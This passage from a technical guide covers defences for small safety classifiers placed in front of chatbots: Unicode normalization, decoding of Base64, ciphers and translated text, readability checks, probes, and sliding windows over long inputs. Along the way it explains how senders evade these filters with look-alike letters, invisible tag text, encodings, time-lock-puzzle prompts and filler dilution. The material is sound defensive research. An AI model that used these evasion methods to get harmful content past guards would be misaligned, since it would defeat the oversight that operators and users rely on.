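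The Consortium says that the table should "definitely not be used" to normalize identifiers such as user names. Skeletons are meant only for comparison with other skeletons. The prototype of the digit 1 is the letter "l", so the skeleton of "Parcel 11" is "Parcel ll". This does no harm when a program converts two names to skeletons and compares them. But if the table were used to clean text before classification, a classifier trained on ordinary text would receive a string it wasn't trained on.

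The table also conflicts with NFKC on 31 of its roughly 6,565 entries, according to the blogger paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. For example, NFKC correctly turns the long s into "s", but the table turns it into "f" because the two look alike. Running NFKC first avoids the wrong letter in such cases.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) compared the full table with a short one of 47 pairs, using nine detectors that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The full table replaced 98.0% of the look-alikes planted in the texts and the short one 61.8%, but the full table didn't restore detection any better. It also changed 15% of the unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and raised the false alarm rate on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors. The short table didn't raise it for any of them. Where harmful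 text is rare, the extra false alarms could easily outweigh the benefit of replacing more look-alikes.

Replacing look-alikes also damages text in other languages. A program that turns every Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one would corrupt any message in Russian. A safer rule is to replace look-alikes only in words that also contain Latin letters, but this misses words made entirely of look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium's example is "scope", which a sender can write entirely in Cyrillic. A system could instead flag every word that mixes alphabets, but it would also flag names that do so for style, such as "Toys-Я-Us" and "HλLF-LIFE".

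### Removing characters that do not display

A system can remove invisible characters simply by deleting everything on a list. *enclawed* (2026), on security software for AI assistants, gives a list that includes the code points U+200B to U+200D. U+200B is the zero-width space from our example. The other two, the zero-width non-joiner and the zero-width joiner, control whether neighbouring characters connect, and some languages need them.

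In Persian, the same six letters mean "names of" without a non-joiner and "a letter" with one. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without its non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a joiner to display properly. Many emoji also depend on joiners. The emoji for a woman who works in technology consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, and deleting the joiner leaves two separate pictures.

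Even the tags block has a legitimate use. The Welsh flag emoji is a black flag followed by invisible tag characters that spell "gbwls", so deleting them leaves a plain black flag. The first version of Microsoft's search rule kept matching harmless messages that contained the flags of England, Scotland or Wales.

A more careful program deletes joiners and non-joiners only where they have no function. The Unicode Consortium's rules for identifiers allow a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, and a joiner or non-joiner after the sign that suppresses a vowel in many Indian scripts. Neither case applies between the "r" and the "c" of "parcel", so the program can delete either character there. The rules don't cover emoji, which need their own exceptions.

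Removing invisible characters can also leave text that is no longer in NFKC form. If an invisible character separates an "e" from a combining accent, NFKC can't merge them, and removing the character leaves them adjacent but unmerged. The program should therefore run NFKC again at the end.

### Spelling and spacing

The first three steps leave "parsel", which consists entirely of ordinary letters. A spelling corrector looks for dictionary words at a small edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. "Parcel", "parse" and "parsec" are all one edit away. A classic method chooses the word with the highest value of

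P(word) × P(typed | word)

where the first factor is how common the word is and the second is how likely a person who meant that word is to type "parsel". With invented but plausible numbers:

- parcel: 0.00002 × 0.001 = 0.00000002
- parse: 0.000002 × 0.0002 = 0.0000000004
- parsec: 0.0000005 × 0.0001 = 0.00000000005

"Parcel" scores 50 times higher, so the corrector chooses it. More advanced correctors also use the surrounding words. But Parsel is also a software library for extracting data from web pages, and a corrector without that name in its vocabulary will wrongly change it to "parcel" in a programmer's question. Correctors can make the same mistake with slang, surnames and dialect words. They also miss typos that produce another real word.

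Changes to spacing are only partly reversible. A program can easily reduce several spaces to one, although this destroys the indentation that gives some code its meaning. Rejoining a split word is harder, because a rule that turns "par cel" into "parcel" could also turn "now here" into "nowhere".

### How much normalization repairs

Shill and Nandi conclude that cleaning removes the Unicode attacks "entirely", which is nearly right for zero-width spaces. Their program restored 97% of the affected documents exactly, and every detector returned to its normal performance. The study didn't test safety classifiers, but the exact restorations are stronger evidence for them than the detectors' recovery, because any classifier gives identical text the same score.

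Cleaning can also prevent false alarms. Zero-width spaces caused one detector to flag 98.5% of human-written documents as AI-written, and cleaning brought this back to 1.0%. Operators may therefore want to remove invisible characters even if they don't expect attacks on their filter.

The short table exactly restored only 31% of the documents with look-alike letters, partly because it lacked one Cyrillic version of the capital "I". Detection on these documents still recovered to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. For documents with extra spaces, reducing repeated spaces brought detection back to between 90% and 100% of its normal level. The program had no spelling corrector, so it left misspellings unchanged.

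In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a classifier built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a larger version of the model behind the smaller Prompt Guard 2. Cleaning incoming text raised detection of AI-written text from 11.05% to 96.98% for text with look-alike letters, and from 1.12% to 96.98% for text with zero-width spaces. Cleaning helped with only these two of the twelve kinds of alteration tested. Cleaning the training data as well made the classifier slightly worse, because it removed altered examples that the model could learn from.

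Both studies used cleaning programs that suited the alterations they tested. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) tested a 421-million-parameter decision model that lost 34.9% of its correct answers when the text contained unfamiliar Unicode changes. A cleaning program that wasn't written to handle those changes reduced the loss only to 23.7%, while one written for them reduced it to 1.5%. Neither program noticeably affected accuracy on unaltered text. Normalization thus works very well on changes that its developers anticipated, but they have to keep extending it as senders find characters it doesn't cover.

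### Giving the recipient the same text

If an operator cleans only the classifier's copy of each message, the classifier and the chatbot can receive different text. For example, a sender might write a friendly greeting and add hidden text in invisible tag characters. The cleaning program deletes the hidden text, so the classifier scores only the greeting, but the chatbot receives the whole original message. Passing the cleaned copy to the chatbot fixes this. Microsoft recommends normalizing email both before filters check it and before an AI assistant reads it.

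*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends that the safety system and the main model handle invisible and look-alike characters in the same way. It also advises operators to compare the original text with the normalized version and raise an alert if normalization removed control or formatting characters. Otherwise, normalization would destroy evidence of possible tampering. The alerts need exceptions for legitimate uses of these characters, such as in Persian text and emoji.

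With a shared copy, any damage from normalization also reaches the recipient. For example, a chatbot can't help with a formula if 2⁵ has become 25. One compromise is to make only light changes to the shared copy, such as NFC and the careful removal of invisible characters, and to give the classifier an additional, heavily normalized version. The system then blocks the message if either version scores above the threshold. A rule-based filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) takes a similar approach, checking four versions of each input, including the original and one with number-for-letter spellings turned back into letters.

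Scoring extra versions of a message takes time and can add false alarms. If four versions each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. The real increase should be smaller, because the versions of an ordinary message are nearly identical and tend to get similar scores.

If the recipients are human, a website can show them the cleaned comment. Microsoft's email filter can instead take a picture of a message and extract the visible text, so that invisible characters never reach the classifier. Misspellings remain in the extracted text because they are visible.

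Systems that combine text from several sources, such as chatbots that add retrieved documents to a user's message, should normalize the text again after joining it. Two normalized strings don't always form a normalized string when joined. For example, if the first ends in "a" and the second begins with a combining circumflex, together they make "â", which NFKC would store as one character. Splitting text doesn't require this step, because any piece of a normalized string is also normalized.

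## Encoded text that the classifier cannot read

Normalization can repair a misspelled or disguised word because most of the word is still there. If the sender encodes the whole message, no ordinary words are left on the surface, and a spelling corrector has nothing to work with. These are some encoded forms of "parcel":

| Form | "parcel" becomes | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet (here three) | sdufho | The number of places, or a few guesses |
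| Morse code | .--. .- .-. -.-. . .-.. | The Morse alphabet |
| Base64, which computers use to send files as text | cGFyY2Vs | A standard decoding program |
| Picture made of characters | The word drawn in large letters built from slashes and dashes | The ability to recognize the shapes |
| Encryption | A string that looks random | The key |

A classifier can't simply learn the Base64 version of each common word. Base64 encodes English text in groups of three characters, turning each group into four new ones, so a word's encoding depends on where in the message the word starts. The word "parcel" alone becomes "cGFyY2Vs", but "a parcel" becomes "YSBwYXJjZWw=", and the two strings share no pair of adjacent characters.

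Encoding also breaks text into more tokens. In an example from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, and the same passage into 294 after a Caesar cipher.

Translating a message into a language that the classifier handles poorly causes similar misses, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups such languages with Base64. The two need different defences because a program can decode Base64 exactly, but a translation program can make mistakes. Zulu is also ordinary writing for millions of people, so an operator shouldn't treat a message as suspicious for being in Zulu.

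### The capability argument

Encoding is a particular problem for small classifiers because of the following argument:

1. The recipient can decode forms that the classifier can't.
2. A classifier can't judge the content of text that it can't decode.
3. The sender chooses the form.
4. So a classifier weaker than the recipient can't catch every harmful message by its content.

The conclusion is fairly modest. A weak classifier might still catch most harmful messages, or flag encoded ones for some reason other than their content.

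The model that receives the encoded text may not be able to read it either. None of the open models tested in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) could decode ROT13, a Caesar cipher that moves each letter 13 places, and Llama-3.1-8B couldn't decode Base64 either. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) altered messages in 19 ways and asked two models to write out the originals. Llama-3.1-8B recovered nothing from 12 of the 19 forms, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model recovered nothing from 14.

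Letting an encoded message past the classifier does little harm if the model that receives it can't decode it. But larger models can decode more, and a model that can run code can decode anything for which it has the method and the key. An operator can test what a model can decode by encoding a few hundred harmless messages and asking the model to write them out in plain text.

Tests of larger guards give the second premise good support. Zhang and colleagues gave 100 harmful prompts to Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which have 8 and 7 billion parameters. Their figures imply that the guards blocked 98 and 99 of the plain-text prompts, respectively. When the prompts were written in any of 12 ciphers and computer encodings, neither guard blocked more than 2, and neither blocked any in Base64. The guards also showed little sign of flagging text just because its format was unusual.

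There is less evidence on small classifiers. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports that Meta's Prompt Guard and another specialized filter, LLM Guard, failed on Base64 and similar encodings. These failures are weak evidence about encoding, because both filters also passed most plain harmful requests. Prompt Guard, which isn't meant to detect such requests, caught no more than 20% in any category, and LLM Guard caught no more than 3.3%. The results for Llama Guard and WildGuard are more informative, because if models at least seven times the size of a small classifier can't read these encodings, a small one is unlikely to do better without special training.

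Using a more capable model as the judge helps but costs more. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters, including general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. On jailbreaks, the general-purpose models had a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median false alarm rate. They were also slower, and the closed ones cost ten to a hundred times as much. Encoding was only one of 13 techniques in the benchmark, so these medians don't show how much of the advantage comes from decoding.

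The third premise is hard to dispute. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet, and each gives a different substitution cipher. A sender can also invent a code and explain it in the message, but the explanation may expose the sender because it usually has to be in plain language.

### What the formal versions prove

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give two formal results about filters that judge meaning. The first applies Rice's theorem to computer code. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore can't always tell whether a program will do something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they cite the long struggle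 to detect malware as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

Their second result covers replies of limited length, which makes it more relevant to chatbots. Suppose a family's chatbot knows what Anna will get for her birthday, and a filter blocks any reply that reveals it. Anna asks the chatbot to answer "It will be sunny" if the present is a bicycle and "It will rain" if it is a book. The filter lets the answer through because it looks like a weather forecast.

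The general proof has four steps:

1. Assume that the model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
2. Assume that if a reply is forbidden, so is a coded version of it that the user can decode.
3. Suppose that the filter allows some replies and forbids others. For any allowed reply, some code turns a forbidden reply into it.
4. The filter doesn't know which codes the user has, so it has to forbid the allowed reply as well, which contradicts step 3.

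The filter must therefore allow every reply or none. This standard is very demanding, since it forbids a weather forecast merely because someone might have given it a secret meaning. The filter in the proof also sees only the reply, not Anna's request, which spells out the code. Glukhov and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't cover filters that check the input or use the model's internal states.

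Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, address input filters directly. Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, calculations that take a long series of steps unless one knows a shortcut. For a toy version, start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can get there faster:

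(7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60

2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60

2⁴ = 16

Real puzzles use numbers too large to factor and require far more squarings. The puzzle's maker knows the factors and can skip the slow calculation that everyone else has to do.

In the proof, the sender encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key. The encrypted request looks like random digits, and the sender uses them to replace the random choices a text generator makes when it picks words. The resulting prompt reads like any other harmless prompt from that generator. The recipient has enough time to recover the digits, solve the puzzle and decrypt the request, but a filter that runs for much less time does not.

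Ball and colleagues also prove several related results:

| Result | Assumption | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues, replies | The model can apply any code that the user describes | A filter that sees only replies must allow all of them or none |
| Ball and colleagues, fast input filters | Time-lock puzzles exist | For some models, no much faster filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones |
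| Ball and colleagues, secret key | One-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse) exist, and the sender shares a secret with the model | The same holds for every filter with a practical running time, even a slow one |
| Ball and colleagues, public key | Public-key encryption exists, and the model has a key pair | The same holds even if the filter knows the public key |
| Ball and colleagues, output filters | Time-lock puzzles exist, and harm can be hard to recognize | Some models can produce harmful replies that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones |
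| Ball and colleagues, rewriting filters | A watermark (a hidden mark in text) can survive certain edits | Some harmful prompts can survive a filter that makes the same edits |

The result on fast input filters most closely matches the case of a small classifier in front of a large model. It also applies to a filter that blocks unreadable text, because the prompt doesn't look encoded. The result on rewriting filters matters for normalization because normalization is a form of rewriting.

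These theorems prove that vulnerable models can exist, but not that any particular chatbot is vulnerable. The model in the main proof has to recover hidden digits from the wording of a prompt and then follow the message they encode. Ball and colleagues accept that this is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than 60 million dollars through an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. Zhang and colleagues cite closer evidence from Fairoze and colleagues (2026), who got prompts based on a similar principle past four production systems and fourteen open guard models. The theorems are a good reason to distrust any promise of complete protection, but an operator can't use them to estimate how many encoded messages a filter will miss in practice.

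### Decoding common forms first

The simplest reply to the first premise is to decode the message before the classifier scores it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, built a program that does this for Llama Guard:

1. It tries to decode the message as Base64.
2. If that fails, it identifies the language and translates Zulu into English.
3. If the message isn't in Zulu, it tries all the Caesar shifts and looks for a version that a language detector recognizes as English.

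The program would turn "sdufho" back into "parcel", although a single word may be too short for reliable language detection. A decoder also has to check that its result is readable. "Delivery" is a valid Base64 string, for example, but it decodes to bytes that don't form text. It is safest to score both the original and the decoded version, as with the extra normalized copies described earlier.

Decoding combined with extra training of the guard raised detection from 2.6% to 98.7% for Base64, from 4.8% to 84.9% for Caesar ciphers and from 32.7% to 76.3% for Zulu. The test covered ten kinds of attack, most of which used no encoding. Across all ten, the guard caught 57.7% of attacks on its own, 76.2% with decoding, 92.3% with extra training and 94.1% with both.

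The test favours the guard's extra training, so it may understate how much decoding would still add. The encoded and translated prompts made up three tenths of the attacks, so the trained guard must have flagged most of them without a decoder. But all its training examples were harmful, and it may have learned to treat the encoding itself as a sign of harm. The harmless prompts in the test were ordinary instructions, so the results don't show how often the guard would flag a harmless message in Base64.

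Yang and colleagues' scores imply that the extra training raised the false alarm rate from about 0.1% to about 1% even on the ordinary instructions. Decoding alone barely changed it. This is a strong argument for decoding where harmful messages are rare.

The Base64 step took 0.2 milliseconds. The Caesar step took 37 milliseconds because the program may have to run the language detector on 25 versions of the text. Together with the Zulu step, they added 11% to the time the 8-billion-parameter guard needed. For a classifier as fast as GLiGuard, the Caesar step could more than double the total time for a short text. An operator might decode Base64 in every message but try the Caesar shifts only when the text doesn't look like any known language.

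A decoder's main limitation is that it handles only the forms its developers included. It can't decrypt a message without the key, and a sender can always switch to another code.

### Blocking text that cannot be read

An operator can instead block any message the classifier can't read. This avoids the second premise, because the system no longer judges the message by its content.

Zychlinski and Kainan propose a test of readability that takes very little compute: the average number of characters per token. Their English passage has 613 characters and becomes 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. The ciphered version also has 613 characters but becomes 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token. Their threshold for GPT-4o's tokenizer is 2.92, so the test flags only the ciphered version.

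They tried this test on about 20,000 English prompts and five altered versions of each, including Base64, a Caesar cipher and reversed text. The test was right at least 99% of the time with all four tokenizers, and it worked on pieces as short as about three tokens. A program can therefore move a small window along a message to find an encoded part inside ordinary text.

These figures are weaker evidence of a low false alarm rate. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the test classified 99.8% of the texts correctly, but five sixths of those texts were altered. If all the errors were on ordinary prompts, the false alarm rate would be as high as about 1.5%. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same texts they used to measure accuracy.

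The test works poorly on Chinese and Arabic, which also produce few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest first using the older GPT-2 tokenizer to recognize such text. That tokenizer splits most Chinese characters into several tokens, each of which decodes on its own to at least one character. The decoded pieces are therefore longer in total than the original text, while for English the two lengths are equal. This check keeps the filter from blocking ordinary Chinese, but detecting encoded messages in such scripts requires another method.

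Harmless messages can also contain text that the classifier cannot read. Programmers paste access keys and file fingerprints into chatbots, and emails and web pages can contain attachments and images encoded in Base64. The study took its ordinary texts from collections of English prompts, which are an easier test. If 2% of the messages to a coding assistant contained encoded strings like these, the filter would block 2,000 out of 100,000 messages for this reason alone. If 1 in 1,000 messages were harmful, only 100 of the 100,000 would be.

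The policy makes more sense for a parcel company's chatbot, whose customers rarely need to send code, though it would still need an exception for tracking numbers. A coding assistant could decode what it can, send images to an image filter, and remove or escalate only what remains. Removing an unreadable attachment and passing on the rest of the message also ensures that the recipient sees only what the classifier could read.

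Glukhov and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the system accepts only inputs and outputs from an approved list. This gives firm control over single messages but makes the chatbot close to a lookup table.

### Checking the recipient's reply

If a model decodes a harmful request and answers in plain English, a filter on the reply can read the answer without knowing the code. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that when systems filtered both prompts and replies, nearly every jailbreak technique tested could be detected by at least one filter.

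Checking the reply means that the large model has to process every encoded request before the filter can reject the answer, so the operator no longer saves computation by blocking the request early. The filter must also hold back at least part of the reply until it has finished checking. If the sender asks for an encoded reply, the filter has the same trouble reading it. It can decode common encodings or block unreadable replies, but blocking would also affect people who asked for a password or a piece of code.

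Two August 2026 articles, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* and Townsend's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, reported that encrypted instructions could get past checks that scan text without decrypting it. A filter on the final reply can come too late for AI agents, which may send data or change files before they answer. It would be safer to treat the output of any decoding or decryption tool as a new message and run the classifier on it before the agent continues.

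### Using the recipient's internal states

Another option is to let the recipient model decode the text and use a probe to judge whether it is harmful. A probe is a very small classifier trained on the model's internal states, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. The probe may detect harmful messages that the model can decode. It will probably miss the others, but those are less of a concern.

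*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested a probe for harmful intent on text in five ciphers that Llama 3.1 couldn't read. The probe's AUC was about 0.60, little better than random guessing (0.50). After researchers trained the model to read the ciphers, the same probe, without retraining, came close to the AUC of 0.999 it had on plain text. This is what an operator would want, since the probe improved when the model became able to understand the messages.

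Results from probes need careful checking, though. In an early analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a probe seemed to show that Llama Guard recognized the harmful content of 77% of prompts in a Caesar cipher but blocked none of them. However, Llama Guard's underlying model couldn't decode that cipher, so the probe had probably picked up surface features of the text. Guards can also pass a prompt even when its harmful content does show up in their internal states, as Zhang and colleagues found for a few prompts with invisible characters.

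Ball and colleagues conclude from their theorems that a safety system needs access to the model's internals. Many operators lack this access because they rent a chatbot from another company and receive only its replies, so they would have to rely on the provider to run the probe. Operators who host their own model can add a probe with little extra computation, but they must retrain it when they change models, and the large model still has to start processing every message.

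## Length limits, windows and padding

A correctly spelled message in plain English can still get past a classifier if it is part of a long text. Large chatbots can read hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, while Prompt Guard 2 reads 512. Many ordinary reports, email threads and conversation histories exceed that limit.

### Why encoders have a fixed window

An encoder like BERT processes all the tokens of a text at the same time, so without a record of their order, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would be the same input. BERT stores this information in a second table, with one row of numbers for each position in the text. The model adds row 1 to the first token, row 2 to the second, and so on. The table has 512 rows, so there is no row for token 513. Stefan and Nisioi (2026), in *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, use a similar encoder to classify answers in political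 interviews, and note that this limit is part of the encoder, so developers can't tune it like other settings. Markers for the start and end of the text usually take up two of the 512 positions, which leaves room for about 400 English words.

Many newer models calculate positions with a formula, so they don't have a position table that can run out of rows. Long texts still take a lot of computation because every layer of a standard encoder compares each token with every other token. A text of 512 tokens requires about 262,000 comparisons per layer, and one of 8,192 tokens requires about 67 million.

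The length of a model's training examples sets another limit, because the model can accept a much longer text and still classify it badly. HaloGuard, for example, has no table of positions, but Astroware trained it on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens.

The model ignores the padding that fills the window after a short text, so this padding does no damage. Harmless text around a harmful message is also sometimes called padding, but the model processes it like any other text. We can call this text filler to avoid confusion.

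### Three ways to lose a message

Suppose the parcel scam from the earlier examples arrives inside a long newsletter about gardening. A classifier can miss it in three ways:

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The classifier never reads part of the text | The scam comes after the 512th token |
| Split evidence | Each window contains only a part of the message that looks harmless alone | "You have won a parcel" is in one window and "Send the delivery fee today" is in another |
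| Dilution | The classifier reads the whole message, but the filler outweighs it | Both sentences are in the same window, among several paragraphs about roses |

Dilution is easiest to understand with a simple classifier that averages its token scores. If 10 tokens score 1 and 500 filler tokens score 0, the average is 10/510, or about 0.02, far below any sensible threshold. The maximum stays at 1 however much filler there is, but a classifier that used the maximum would raise a false alarm whenever it misjudged a single harmless token.

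Spammers exploited dilution long before current language models. In 2005, Lowd and Meek studied "good word" attacks, in which a spammer adds words that are common in legitimate mail. Spam filters of the time summed the evidence from all the words in a message, so enough innocent words could cancel out the suspicious ones.

Modern encoders don't weigh all tokens equally. They use a mechanism called attention, which gives each token a raw score for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

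weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Attention reduces dilution by filler tokens but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose one important token has an attention score of 4 and 500 filler tokens have a score of 0. Since e⁴ is about 55, the important token gets a weight of 55/555, or about 10%, compared with 0.2% in a plain average. With 5,000 filler tokens, the same score gives it a weight of only about 1%.

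The best measurements of dilution come from larger guards. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 guard models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting. It placed harmful and harmless samples inside Wikipedia text and varied the total length. As the length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of harmful texts the guards caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points. The catch rate of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the largest model, fell from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard's fell from 86% to almost zero.

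This drop could be due to the filler or to the length. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues made a second set of long texts by repeating only the harmful sample. Detection fell from 76% to 25% with filler and from 85% to 68% with copies, so length alone lowers detection somewhat, but filler accounts for most of the loss. They also measured attention to the harmful passage in six of the guards, and it fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the filler grew.

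Wikipedia articles are unusual chatbot input, so the researchers repeated the test with real conversations, computer code and Chinese text as filler. Detection fell by 41, 35 and 33 points respectively. The guards did better when the harmful passage was at the start or end of the text than in the middle, so operators testing a classifier on long texts should try the harmful passage in several positions.

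None of these guards is small, and small classifiers may be more sensitive to filler. However, a 512-token window holds only about 400 words, which limits how much filler can surround a message. In the tests of six guards, F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms, fell only from 82.7 at 250 words to 80.7 at 500, but it was 73.8 at 1,000 words and 40.2 at 32,000. A short window therefore gives some protection against dilution, but it requires more truncation or splitting.

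### Truncation, chunks and sliding windows

A system can handle a text longer than its window by truncating it, splitting it into separate chunks, or sliding an overlapping window along it.

Truncation needs only one pass through the model. A classifier with a 512-token window reads about 5% of a 10,000-token text. Which part the system keeps makes little difference to security. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that cutting the end of a conversation discards the latest message, and cutting the start discards the context.

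Truncation can look acceptable in tests that have few long texts and no attackers. Stefan and Nisioi compared three ways of handling long interview answers, and got an F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.67 using only the first 512 tokens, 0.68 averaging over all windows and 0.70 taking the maximum. Only 29% of their texts exceeded 512 tokens, so the choice made no difference for most of them. Unlike a spammer who knows about the filter, the politicians also had no reason to put their evasive remarks after token 512.

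Classifying a long text in separate chunks covers all of it. Meta recommends this for long prompts with *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, and advises operators to scan the chunks in parallel to save time. The usual rule is to flag the text if any chunk scores above the threshold. This also limits dilution, because filler in one chunk can't lower the score of another. However, a chunk boundary may split a harmful passage in two.

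Sliding windows reduce this problem because they overlap. The distance between the starts of neighbouring windows is called the stride. For a text of L tokens, a window of W and a stride of S, the number of passes is

passes = ⌈(L − W) / S⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A text that fits in the window needs one pass. For 10,000 tokens with a window of 512 and a stride of 256, this gives

(10,000 − 512) / 256 = 37.06, which rounds up to 38

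38 + 1 = 39 passes

The overlap also determines how long a passage can be without any risk that every window cuts it. A passage of up to W − S + 1 tokens always lies completely inside at least one window. The following table compares some settings for a text of 10,000 tokens:

| Method | Window | Stride | Passes | Longest passage certain to be whole in some window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 512 | none | 1 | No guarantee after the first 512 tokens |
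| Separate chunks | 512 | 512 | 20 | 1 token |
| Sliding window | 512 | 256 | 39 | 257 tokens |
| Sliding window, smaller stride | 512 | 128 | 76 | 385 tokens |
| Sliding window, larger window | 4,096 | 2,048 | 4 | 2,049 tokens |

The last row is an example from *HaloGuard 1.0*. Each of its four passes covers eight times as many tokens as a pass in the 39-pass setup, so the difference in compute is smaller than the difference in the number of passes. The windows are also more than three times as long as the longest inputs in HaloGuard's training, so an operator should test the model at this length first. *HaloGuard 1.0* also suggests windows of 1,024 tokens with a stride of 512, which would take 19 passes.

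Many passes through a small window can take less computation than one pass through a large one. In a standard encoder, 39 windows of 512 tokens require about 10 million comparisons per layer, while a single pass over all 10,000 tokens would require 100 million. The windows are also independent, so a GPU can process several at once.

Many BERT-style classifiers base their verdict on the marker at the start of the text. If the software adds this marker before splitting the tokens into windows, only the first window has it. Stefan and Nisioi split their texts this way, but they also trained their classifier on windows without the marker. An operator who uses a finished classifier should add the markers to every window to match its training data.

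Overlapping windows help mainly when the harmful text stays together. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested small guards from Meta, IBM and others on very long prompts. They found that up to 100% of the prompts got through when no single window held enough evidence, even if the windows overlapped. In the parcel example, a smaller stride can't put the two sentences in the same window if they are 1,000 tokens apart and the window holds 512.

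### How false alarms add up

If any flagged window blocks the whole text, each extra window is another chance of a false alarm, just like each extra normalized copy of a message. Suppose that a classifier has a false alarm rate of f per window and that the windows are independent. The false alarm rate for a text with n windows is then

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 39 windows and a false positive rate of 1% per window, the chance of flagging at least one window in a harmless document is 1 − 0.99³⁹, or about 32%. A classifier that looks accurate on short messages would therefore block nearly a third of harmless 10,000-token documents. At 0.1% per window, it would block about 4%. To keep that share at 1%, it could flag only about 1 in 3,900 harmless windows.

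Real windows aren't independent. With a stride of half the window length, neighbouring windows share half their tokens, and even windows that don't overlap tend to share the document's topic and style. False alarms therefore cluster in certain documents, such as a history of poisons, where many windows may be flagged. If the classifier always gave all 39 windows the same result, the false alarm rate for the document would stay at 1%. The real rate will usually be between 1% and 32%.

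Chen and colleagues measured this effect when they cut texts into separate chunks for six guards. These are the average false alarm rates, with the number of chunks in brackets:

| Length of text | 64-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|
| About 250 words | 22% (4) | 14% (1) |
| About 4,000 words | 44% (64) | 22% (8) |
| About 32,000 words | 75% (512) | 35% (64) |

If 64 chunks each had an independent 14% chance of a false alarm, almost every document would be flagged. The actual rate was 35%, so assuming independence greatly overstates the problem here. However, the researchers had used guard models to remove filler that looked unsafe, which isn't done to ordinary documents. The rates also start high, partly because safety benchmarks include harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. The table is better evidence that false alarms increase with the number of chunks than it is of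 how many a particular operator would get.

An operator can measure the false alarm rate on long documents by running the classifier on a few thousand harmless ones and recording the highest window score in each. The threshold that 1% of these documents exceed gives a false alarm rate of about 1% per document, even if the scores of windows in the same document are correlated. This threshold will be higher than the one for short messages, so the classifier will miss more harmful passages in long texts. Setting separate thresholds for different lengths keeps it from also missing more harmful short messages.

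The system can also require more than one suspicious window, for instance by averaging the two highest scores, so that a single odd window has less influence. This works well with overlapping windows, because a harmful passage often appears in two of them, but it can miss a short passage that falls in only one.

### An audit of kNNGuard

All these failures can occur in the same system. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) studied kNNGuard, a guard that needs no training of its own. It compares each prompt with 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples, then decides by a vote among the 13 most similar, weighted by similarity.

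kNNGuard makes this comparison in two ways. One uses a language model's internal states at the last token of the prompt, and the other uses MiniLM, a small encoder that converts text into a list of numbers. The final score gives more weight to whichever comparison has the clearer result. The language models in the audit had about 4 billion parameters, so kNNGuard as a whole isn't a small classifier, but MiniLM has the same kind of input limit as one.

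Ronchetti found three causes of failure on long texts:

- The internal states of the language model change as a text gets longer. All the examples were short, so a long prompt looked unlike both the allowed and the rejected ones.
- MiniLM truncates its input at 256 tokens.
- The language model has to compress the whole prompt into its state at the last token, which dilutes a short harmful passage.

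The audit reports its results as AUROC (the same measure as the AUC mentioned earlier), which is how often a harmful text scores higher than a harmless one. If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect classifier gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

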